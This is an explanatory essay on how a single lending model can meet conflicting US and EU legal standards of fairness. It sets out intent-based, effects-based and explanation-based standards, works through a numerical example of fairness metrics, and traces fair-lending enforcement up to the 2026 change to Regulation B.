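# Building a Single AI System That Satisfies Conflicting Legal Standards of Fairness

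## One lending model and three kinds of legal standard

Credit scoring is the use of statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. US lenders have relied on algorithms for most of the half-century in which the law has forbidden them to discriminate, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study by Black, Bogen and colleagues based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. A lender can usually use the same model in another jurisdiction with little technical change, but the law governing the scores changes at the border, sometimes a great deal. Employers and insurers that use one model in many places have much the same problem, but consumer credit has the longest record of enforcement and is the clearest example.

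A hypothetical lender offers unsecured personal loans, which are not backed by a house or car, in New Jersey, Massachusetts, several other US states and the European Union. It wants to build, test and maintain one model for all these places. In the United States, its loans fall under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), each state's civil rights law, and Regulation B, the rules that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) uses to implement ECOA. In the European Union, the main law is *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit up to EUR 100,000 and excludes mortgages. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states are to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

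### What the laws require

All of these laws name protected characteristics, traits such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids or limits differences in treatment, but their lists only partly overlap. The federal list, restated in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) add disability, sexual orientation, pregnancy and several more. Article 6 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 names nationality and place of residence alongside the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though it allows different conditions of credit where objective criteria justify them. An applicant's address is therefore sensitive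 information under the directive, while the federal list does not explicitly cover place of residence.

The duties attached to these lists fall into three kinds.

An intent-based standard forbids making a decision or designing a decision rule because of a protected characteristic. US lawyers call a violation disparate treatment. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from fourteen State Attorneys General, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. The lending equivalent would be a scorecard that subtracts ten points from every woman. Regulation B prohibits this. A scoring system may use age, so long as it does not count against an elderly applicant, but it may not use any other item on the federal list as a variable.

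The same standard also covers some proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic without mentioning it. A postcode may be a proxy for race simply because the two correlate, or because someone chose it to stand in for race. Regulation B now covers neutral criteria only in the second sense, when a creditor designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Because the rule includes advantage as well as disadvantage, it applies even when the creditor's purpose is benevolent.

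An effects-based standard forbids neutral practices that have unjustified unequal effects on a protected group, whatever the motive. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has changed address in the past two years, and this policy turns away a much larger share of applicants from one national-origin group than of everyone else. Under the New Jersey rules, which cover lending institutions, the policy is unlawful unless the lender needs it to serve a substantial and legitimate interest that is not itself discriminatory. Even then, the policy is unlawful if the lender could use a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that would achieve the same interest with a smaller disparity.

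US law calls this kind of liability disparate impact, and European and UK lawyers call it indirect discrimination. The two concepts are related but not the same. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) argues that European notions of discrimination are not equivalent to the American ones, and that much technical work on fairness has started from the American ones. The American position is currently split. The attorneys general maintain that their states' laws cover discrimination by intent or effect. But since July 21, 2026, the date Orrick gives in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), Regulation B has stated that ECOA contains no "effects test". That change is under challenge in a federal court in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

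An explanation-based standard requires a lender to give reasons to anyone it refuses or anyone a machine decides about. Under Article 18 of the EU directive, in the copy that Lawplayer hosts, when a creditor assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of its logic and risks. The American counterpart is the adverse action notice, in which a creditor must tell a refused applicant the main reasons. Both are meant to produce statements such as "your debts are too high for your income." Neither rule is about equality between groups, so a lender could treat every group identically and still break it by sending refusals that nobody can understand.

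### Blind and aware models

An early design choice that affects everything else is whether the model takes protected characteristics as inputs when it decides (an aware model) or not (a blind model). Regulation B makes blindness the norm for US lenders, with an exception for age. Many participants told Black and colleagues about reviews that check each input for this purpose. One regulator described red, yellow and green lists of variables. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit.

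Blindness only restricts the inputs a model uses when it makes a decision, so a lender may hold data on race or sex and use it to test a blind model. A blind model can still produce very different results for different groups, because their incomes, employment and credit histories differ.

The model can also be systematically wrong about groups. Calibration means that people with the same predicted risk default at the same rate, whatever their group. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, 50 from each of two groups, and that 5 people in the first group and 10 in the second will default. If the model doesn't use group membership, its best estimate is 15 percent for everyone. That is correct for the 100 applicants together, but the true rates are 10 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, so the model overestimates the first group's risk and underestimates the second's.

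*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial-technology lender, describes miscalibration that the lender could correct by including race and gender in its risk model. According to the audit, doing so would violate US fair-lending law. In that data, the lender could not have both predictions that are accurate for each group and a model that ignores group membership.

### Two groups of a thousand applicants

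A numerical example helps explain the measures that lawyers and statisticians argue over. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. If given loans, 800 applicants in A and 600 in B would repay. The model approves 800 applicants from A and 600 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
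| Approved | 800 | 600 |
| Approved and repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and default | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 120 | 340 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 15% |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here that outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 80 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Each group's approval rate happens to equal its base rate, but the people approved are not all people who would repay. In A, the model approves 800 people, 80 of whom will default, and refuses 80 others who would have repaid.

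The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of the comparison group. With B as the protected group, the ratio is 60 percent divided by 80 percent, or 0.75. Participants told Black and colleagues that lenders use this ratio, along with other statistics, to test for disparate impact. Lenders act on the result in different ways because no regulator had prescribed a method or a threshold.

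In the next two measures, "positive" means that the model approved the applicant. The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who would repay. It is 90 percent in both groups (720 of 800 in A and 540 of 600 in B), so a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of approval in either. The false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default. It is 40 percent in A (80 of 200) and 15 percent in B (60 of 400), so a future defaulter from group A is well over twice as likely to get a loan as one from group B. This does not clearly favour group A, since a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off.

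The table doesn't show whether the model is calibrated. Calibration compares people with the same predicted risk, and refused applicants can have different predicted risks. A calibrated model can therefore refuse applicants who would default at a rate of 60 percent in A and 85 percent in B. Suppose the model sorts everyone into three grades, with predicted default risks of 10, 50 and 90 percent, and approves only the 10 percent grade. If 150 of A's refused applicants are in the 50 percent grade and 50 are in the 90 percent grade, the expected defaults are 75 plus 45, or 120. If 50 of B's are in the 50 percent grade and 350 are in the 90 percent grade, the expected defaults are 25 plus 315, or 340. Both totals match the table, so its figures are consistent with a model that is calibrated in every grade.

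The same decisions are therefore equal by some measures and unequal by others. Whenever base rates differ between groups, impossibility theorems limit which measures a lender can equalise at the same time. Better prediction would not close the approval gap. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 800 members of A and the 600 members of B who will repay, and the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.75.

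The gap does not seem justified merely because a model's predicted default rates for each group match that group's historical rates. Past default rates depend on who got loans before, on what terms, and on what else was happening to their incomes. Matching them also doesn't show whether another model would serve the business as well with a smaller gap. One institution in the interviews, however, considered the fair-lending risk low and the business justification satisfactory when the rates matched.

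The example is also simpler than real lending because it includes the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, which a real lender never observes.

### Why the question is hard

A lawyer applying an intent-based standard can conclude little from this table. Two lenders could produce the same figures, one by using a blind model built on income and repayment history and the other by deliberately keeping group B's approvals down. Only the second has broken the rule, and the evidence for that is in the inputs, the design records and the reasons people had for their choices.

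A lawyer applying an effects-based standard would naturally start with the table, which shows that group B's approval rate is three-quarters of group A's. Even if the lender meant well, it has to argue that the model is necessary to a legitimate interest and that no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

Sixty members of group B who would have repaid were refused loans. Under an explanation-based standard, the lender has to tell each of them, in words they can follow, how the information in their file led to the refusal. This may be hard when the model combines hundreds of inputs. A true positive rate of 90 percent doesn't explain any one applicant's refusal, and neither does an assurance that nobody meant them harm.

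The three inquiries concern why and how the lender decided, what resulted, and what the lender can say about the decision. Satisfying one is poor evidence of satisfying another. But laws conflict in the strict sense only when one forbids a step that another requires. If a state has an effects-based standard and the federal regulation does not, a lender can often comply with both by meeting the more demanding one everywhere. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that what is legally fair in one country may contradict the law of another, but this needs to be checked case by case.

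A real conflict is most likely when the lender changes its model in order to help one group. Suppose it finds that dropping one input would raise group B's approvals without increasing defaults. The New Jersey rules give it a strong reason to drop the input. But if it does so in order to help group B, someone may object that it has designed a decision rule because of a protected characteristic. Regulation B's language about advantaging people gives that objection some support, though how much is disputed. A duty to explain decisions can add another difficulty, for instance if the fairer model is harder to explain.

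Another difficulty is that most of these duties set no numerical threshold. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), named after the US law on unfair and deceptive practices, notes that scholars have given limited attention to turning legal doctrines into measurable criteria for credit models. For Europe, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* finds a gap between statistical measures and the context-sensitive, often intuitive tests that the Court of Justice uses. Passing a standard therefore has to mean something like having a defence that a regulator or court in that place would probably accept, rather than reaching a set score. This is a matter of degree and can change when the law does.

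The question is whether any system can meet all three kinds of standard everywhere the lender uses it. The system includes the model, the cut-off for approval, the tests the lender runs, the records it keeps and the letters it sends. Some of these can vary from place to place while the model stays the same. One workable design is enough to show that such a system exists, but proving that none exists requires showing that no design could comply with all the laws at once, not just that a particular model fails somewhere.

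## How fair-lending enforcement developed, from 1968 to the rule change of 2026

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 was the first modern federal statute against discrimination in lending. It covers home sales, rentals and loans, and at first it prohibited discrimination based on race, colour, religion and national origin. ECOA followed in 1974, after complaints that lenders ignored wives' incomes or required a husband's signature. It applies to every kind of credit, including the hypothetical lender's unsecured personal loans, but the 1974 version covered only sex and marital status. Congress re-enacted it in 1976, adding the other characteristics it protects today. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B and administered it until the CFPB took over in 2011.

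Neither statute specified how to prove discrimination. If a bank's manual required married women to find a co-signer, the manual was the proof. Without such a document, an applicant had to show why a loan officer had refused her, and the evidence was in the lender's files or the loan officer's mind.

### The "effects test"

Employment law provided a way around this problem. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly restricted Black workers at one plant to its labour department. In 1965 it dropped that policy and made transfers depend on a high-school diploma or, a few months later, passing scores on two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in the new requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court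 ruled for the workers anyway, because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court added that workers could answer an employer's justification by showing that another selection method would serve the employer as well with less racial effect. The "less discriminatory alternative" in today's lending disputes comes from this ruling.

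Congressional committees extended the idea to credit. In its report on the 1976 Act, the Senate committee told courts and agencies that they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named both cases as guides. Relying on that report and a similar one from the House, the Board added a footnote to Regulation B in 1977 stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" for creditworthiness decisions. The Board's official commentary of 1985 set out much the same test that New Jersey's rules now apply.

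This was a weak legal basis. Committee reports are not law, and these accompanied the 1976 Act, two years after the words "discriminate against any applicant" entered the statute. The weakness made little practical difference for almost fifty years, because the federal agencies all accepted the test.

### What mortgage data could prove

An effects-based claim needs figures for whole groups, and at first only mortgage lenders had to publish any. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) made them report where they lent. That was enough to raise suspicions of redlining, the practice of avoiding neighbourhoods because of who lives there. In 1989 Congress extended the reports to cover every application, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision.

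The first such data, for 1990, showed that lenders had refused 33.9 percent of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, 21.4 percent of Hispanic applicants and 14.4 percent of white applicants. If every applicant not refused counts as approved, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was about 0.77. Such disparities could prompt an effects-based inquiry into a lender. But because the data lacked credit histories, debts and property values, they could not show that a lender had treated two similar people differently.

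The Justice Department's case against Decatur Federal, a savings and loan association in Atlanta, shows how much more an intent-based claim required. It followed a 1988 newspaper series, "The Color of Money", which reported that Atlanta's lenders made far more loans in white neighbourhoods than in Black ones with similar incomes. The department's statisticians found that race still helped to predict refusals after they accounted for the credit information in Decatur's own loan files. Investigators also found that Decatur had drawn its official service area to leave out much of Black Atlanta and did little to market its loans there. In 1992 Decatur settled without admitting liability and paid $1 million to 48 Black applicants it had refused. The department's case depended on showing differences in treatment, and the statistics made innocent explanations for those differences less believable.

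In the same year, four economists at or connected with the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, led by Alicia Munnell, tried to fill the gaps in the HMDA data for Boston. Their study, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, collected 38 more facts about each of some 3,000 applications from 1990. Lenders had refused 28 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants and about 11 percent of the white ones. The economists estimated that lenders would still have refused 17 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants if their finances and properties had been the same as those of the white applicants. Credit and property characteristics therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap, leaving six percentage points unexplained.

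Critics disputed the remainder. The economist Stan Liebowitz found errors in the data and argued that the effect depended on them. David Horne, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, re-examined lenders' files and found reasons for some refusals that the study's variables did not capture. Others, including Gary Becker, argued that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the ones they approved should default less often than white borrowers, which the available figures did not show.

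The default argument is weaker than it sounds because it compares average default rates, while a stricter cut-off affects applicants at the margin. A group held to a stricter cut-off can still have an average default rate as high as another group's if many of its members are just above that cut-off. The data errors were a more serious objection. Stephen Ross and John Yinger reanalysed the Boston data in *The Color of Credit* (2002) and found that the gap survived most of the proposed corrections. They also pointed out that the gap might come partly from neutral underwriting rules that disadvantaged minority applicants more than others. So even a study with 38 extra variables could not show which of the two legal standards the lenders had broken, if either.

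### Why examiners mattered more than courts

In 1994 the Justice Department, the banking regulators and several other agencies issued a joint policy statement on discrimination in lending. It recognised three kinds of proof: open statements of discrimination, evidence that a lender had treated comparable applicants differently, and evidence of disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, cites the statement in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) as evidence that the federal government held one view of ECOA until 2026.

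The statement's main readers were bank examiners and the people who had to satisfy them. Federal supervisors inspect banks regularly, whether or not anyone has complained. To look for differences in treatment, an examiner can choose one loan product and compare the files of refused minority applicants with those of approved white applicants who look no stronger. The examiner can then check whether the bank had a reason for the difference and whether the file supports it. According to NFHA, agencies have looked for redlining by examining the boundaries of a bank's service area, where it advertises and places branches and loan officers, and how many applications it receives from minority areas compared with similar lenders.

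Examiners had more influence over ordinary practice than judges did, for several reasons. A refused applicant seldom knows how the lender treated anyone else, but an examiner can read every file. Lawsuits were rare, while a bank could expect another examination. A bank could also settle an examiner's concern by changing a policy, without publicity or an admission. A concern left unresolved could lead to a federal lawsuit. Since 1991, as the CFPB notes in the 2026 rule, agencies have had to refer a creditor to the Justice Department if they believe it has a pattern or practice of discouraging or denying applications in violation of ECOA.

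No regulator published a passing threshold, so lenders ran their own statistical tests to prepare for regulators' questions. Congress encouraged this in 1996 with legal incentives for creditors that test themselves and correct the problems they find. Some industry groups objected to how regulators used their discretion. One told the CFPB that credit unions had faced "unpredictable and shifting" findings. Another accused the Bureau of using the effects test to press independent mortgage banks to open branches, which ECOA does not require.

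Ranking examiners above courts is partly an inference, because examinations are confidential. The ranking also fits banks better than online lenders, many of which had no federal examiner before the CFPB. But the two largest mortgage settlements of the next period both started with referrals from supervisors.

### Settlements over discretionary prices

Countrywide Financial, once among the largest US mortgage lenders, set a base price for each loan according to the borrower's risk and the loan's features. It then let its loan officers and outside brokers charge more. The policy did not mention race. According to the Justice Department, more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher fees or rates between 2004 and 2008 than white borrowers with similar credit. The department also said that more than 10,000 received subprime loans, which cost more and are meant for people with weak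 credit, when similar white borrowers got prime loans. Countrywide, by then part of Bank of America, settled in December 2011 for $335 million.

Wells Fargo settled in July 2012 over much the same conduct, mostly by independent brokers. It paid $125 million for about 34,000 borrowers and $50 million to help people in affected cities with down payments. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

The pricing claims relied mainly on an effects-based standard. The department identified a neutral policy, discretion over price, and showed its effects, without having to prove that thousands of brokers had each meant to overcharge anyone. The subprime claims were closer to ordinary claims of different treatment, since they compared borrowers with similar qualifications. Both companies settled, so no court had to separate the two theories.

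The CFPB and the Justice Department relied more heavily on the effects test in their case against Ally Financial, a car-loan company. The Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans, so the agencies had only ECOA to rely on, and without an effects test they would have needed evidence of intent. Car dealers arranged Ally's loans and could add a markup to the interest rate Ally quoted. In December 2013 the agencies alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid markups 0.20 to 0.29 percentage points higher than those paid by white borrowers. Ally had no record of borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it from names and addresses. Ally paid $80 million to about 235,000 borrowers, plus an $18 million penalty. Critics thought the agencies had overreached. In 2018 Congress revoked the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending but did not change ECOA or Regulation B.

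Ally's compensation came to about $340 per borrower. Someone who pays that much extra over several years has no reason to suspect discrimination and little reason to sue. The pattern was visible only in aggregate data, which is the strongest practical argument for an effects-based standard. It is also why opponents distrust the standard, since findings from aggregate data depend on the choice of comparison group and statistical controls.

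These cases gave lenders a good reason to automate pricing. A model that sets the same price for identical applications removes the discretion that cost Countrywide, Wells Fargo and Ally so much, but it doesn't prevent neutral inputs from putting one group at a disadvantage.

### Two tests of the effects standard in 2015 and 2025

The Supreme Court did not decide whether any lending or housing statute covered discriminatory effects until 2015, when it ruled on the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Dallas non-profit had challenged how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing. From 1999 to 2008, the state agency approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed units in areas where less than 10 percent of residents were white, and 37.4 percent in areas where at least 90 percent were. The non-profit argued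 that this kept poorer Black families out of white suburbs.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act covers disparate impact. Justice Kennedy relied on its text, on earlier decisions about similar laws and on Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act, passed after all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had read it that way. But his opinion also narrowed the claim. Besides showing a statistical gap, the plaintiff has to identify a particular policy and show that it causes the gap. The defendant may keep policies that serve a valid interest. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy. For a lender with a scoring model, the policy could be one input, a cut-off or perhaps the whole model, and the outcome of a case can depend on which of these the plaintiff must isolate.

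Few public cases have examined an automated credit model. In one prominent example, the online lender Upstart agreed to an outside review, known as the Upstart monitorship. A settlement in July 2025 dealt in more detail with a model's contents. Andrea Joy Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, had investigated Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used algorithms to decide applications. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Campbell alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, and to refusal notices that did not give the real reasons.

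Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test and document its models. The claim about college default rates relied on an effects-based standard, and the claim about notices relied on an explanation-based one. Campbell brought the case under both ECOA and Massachusetts consumer law, so the state had its own grounds for it. But no court tested her evidence, and the settlement did not establish how large a disparity is too large.

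### The reversal

By then federal policy had already turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which committed the government to eliminating it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot amend ECOA, but it can change how agencies enforce the law. In July 2025, before the regulation changed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

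The CFPB proposed its change to Regulation B in November 2025 and adopted it unaltered on 22 April 2026. It received about 64,500 comments on the proposal. Most opposed the change, including those from state attorneys general, members of Congress and consumer groups. Many industry groups supported it, but according to NFHA, the Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart and the payments company Block, told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability provided a "pro-innovation framework" for preventing discrimination. The CFPB answered objections about the change's consequences by saying that "policy cannot override the law", so its case depends on whether it has read the statute correctly.

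The Bureau's argument starts from *Inclusive Communities*, in which Kennedy wrote that a discrimination law covers effects if its wording refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's "mindset", and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Bureau found such wording in the employment law in *Griggs*, which forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no similar phrase. It forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The Bureau concluded that Congress had prohibited only disparate treatment, and that the Board was wrong in 1977 to rely on committee reports without analysing the text.

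Opponents replied that "on the basis of" refers to effects, since the Supreme Court had used those words in *Griggs* to describe what the employment law forbids. NFHA argued that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it chose them. The CFPB responded that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in that case, so little can be inferred from either phrase. The CFPB seems right on this narrow point. Congress could have borrowed the phrase along with the doctrine, but lawyers also use it when they mean intent.

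The opponents have a better argument under the Fair Housing Act. Its section on selling and renting homes contains the phrase "otherwise make unavailable." Its section on home loans simply forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and other characteristics, much as ECOA does. *Inclusive Communities* held that both sections cover effects.

The Bureau answers that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on a 1979 case, *Board of Education v. Harris*, in which a clause that plainly covered effects stood beside a vaguer one. The home-loan section also stands beside a provision that suggests it covers effects, an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. An appraiser who considers the local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless the section covered effects. The Bureau considers ECOA's exceptions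 different because they allow creditors to ask about marital status or to use age in a sound scoring system, which would otherwise be disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but a court that accepts it must give nearly identical prohibitions on lending discrimination different meanings because of the provisions around them.

Another dispute concerns ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Opponents read this as proof that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the phrase may only distinguish degrees of intent. Neither reading does much to settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact, because the provision applies to the whole statute, including the duty to send notices. A creditor can send a notice late by accident, so the phrase would have a purpose even if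 ECOA did not cover disparate impact.

The legislative history favours the opponents, if a court will consider it. Besides the committee reports, consumer groups cited a draft of the 1974 law that defined discrimination as making "any invidious distinction". A witness warned that "invidious" might suggest a need to prove intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. NFHA adds that bills to restrict ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Failed bills are weak evidence, since Congress rejects proposals for many reasons. The deleted definition is stronger evidence because it defined the word now in dispute, but it only suggests what a subcommittee thought.

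Opponents also cited court decisions, above all one from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Miller v. American Express Co.* (1982) concerned a widow whose card the company had cancelled automatically when her husband, the main cardholder, died. The court held that she did not have to prove discriminatory intent. By the CFPB's count, one other appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reached a similar conclusion, in a decision the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds, and two more assumed the point without deciding it. The Bureau objects that none of these courts analysed the statute's wording. Nine courts had agreed about the Fair Housing Act by 1988. ECOA had far fewer such rulings, partly because agencies enforced it through examinations and settlements. These changed what lenders did for decades but produced almost no precedent that could protect the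 effects test when the agencies changed their minds.

### What the new rule leaves in place

The amended Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also narrowed enforcement against intentional discrimination. The old version barred statements that would discourage people from applying, and its official commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The new version covers only words and images. Supervisors had used lenders' decisions about where to put branches or advertise as evidence in redlining cases. According to NFHA, these decisions no longer count as discouragement, even when a lender makes them with discriminatory intent. The CFPB replies that ECOA still reaches other discriminatory conduct.

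Lenders that supported the rule asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race and sex to check their models, since other laws still require attention to effects. The CFPB declined to answer, saying that the question was too detailed for a regulation and that it does not administer the other laws. So the hypothetical lender has no federal assurance that it may run the tests it needs for New Jersey.

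Some effects-based liability remains in federal law after the rule. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Fair Housing Act still applies to loans secured on a home and to loans for improving or maintaining one. An unsecured personal loan for a new roof may therefore fall under an effects-based federal standard when the same loan for a wedding does not. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC maintains that disparate-impact claims would survive because the Supreme Court has held that the Act itself allows them.

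NCLC also notes that a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA if a court rejects the Bureau's interpretation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means and do not have to defer to an agency. But ECOA protects a creditor that complies in good faith with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. It is unclear how much this would help a lender that stopped testing its models.

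Evidence of how lenders have reacted is mixed. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. But two of the plaintiffs challenging the rule, the consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, and NFHA's complaint alleges that both have already lost work as clients cut back. They must show harm in order to sue, which gave them a strong reason to emphasise it. Still, if lenders had been testing mainly for their examiners, one would expect orders to drop.

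Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The FTC enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders.

### The lawsuits

NFHA, BLDS, SolasAI and Rise Economy, a Californian non-profit, sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the Bureau ignored evidence and skipped required procedures, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue it. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, both sides have agreed to seek a decision without a trial, and Judge Beryl Howell's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. According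 to the blog, the loser will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau about ECOA.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges the same three changes: the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouragement, and new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have trouble getting credit. Rouzer reports that the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC represent the plaintiffs. The two trial courts could issue conflicting rulings, and a lender could spend a year or more unsure which version of Regulation B will last.

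State law is also in dispute. In September 2026, the fourteen attorneys general behind the multistate guidance promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Earlier that month, the Mortgage Bankers Association had asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the court agrees, a lender could no longer comply with both state and federal law by following the stricter of the two.

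## Listing what intent-based and effects-based laws require in each place

The hypothetical lender's engineers need to know what to test before courts settle these disputes. They first have to turn each law into conditions they can check, either on the model or on the record of how they built it.

### What an intent-based standard forbids

The simplest condition is that the model does not take a protected characteristic as an input. An engineer can test this by changing only an applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the score stays the same, as it always will if the model does not receive that field.

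In US law, neither a good motive nor accurate statistics excuses illegal discrimination. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average, which both sides accepted as true. The Supreme Court still ruled against the employer, because the employment statute protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. A lender that scored applicants by the true average default rate for their sex would be in much the same position.

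Intent-based laws treat neutral inputs differently. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, although nearly all of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts often apply the same distinction under discrimination statutes. So a lender does not intentionally discriminate merely by keeping a model that it knows approves fewer women, if it keeps the model because it predicts default well.

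The intent-based standard therefore applies to the choice of model as well as to its inputs, and testing a finished model cannot show why someone chose it. Courts infer purpose from emails, design documents, the order of events and departures from normal procedure. If a lender added an input that did not improve accuracy a month after a manager complained about the number of immigrants applying, the timing would be evidence against the lender. The second condition is that the lender has a business reason, independent of any protected characteristic, for each input, cut-off and model it chose, and that it wrote the reason down at the time.

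The nearest European and UK concept is direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It requires no hostile motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

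A Finnish tribunal applied the idea to credit scoring in 2018. A finance company had refused a man credit after scoring him partly on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination and prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

*Manhart* shows that US law, like European law, does not require a bad motive when a rule openly uses a protected characteristic. The two differ in how they treat neutral inputs. Under Regulation B, the treatment of a neutral input depends on why the creditor designed or applied it. Under UK and EU law, an input that matches a protected characteristic exactly can count as that characteristic, whatever the designer intended. Receipt of maternity pay, which a lender might find in bank transaction data, is a plausible example.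 The lender's third condition, which applies in Europe, is that it uses no such input. If the match is only partial, a European court will usually treat the case as indirect discrimination, which a lender can justify.

Direct discrimination normally has no such defence, though age is again an exception. UK law lets financial firms use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source.

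### The three steps of an effects claim

In US law, a person bringing an effects claim must first identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity that disadvantages a protected group.

The disparity has to be larger than chance would readily produce. In the earlier example, the lender approved 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of almost ten standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With only 20 applicants in each group, 16 and 12 approvals would give the same adverse impact ratio, 0.75, but the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be accidental. At a very large lender, even a small gap can be more than chance would readily produce. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 81 and 80 percent differ by more than five standard errors, though the difference is hardly important.

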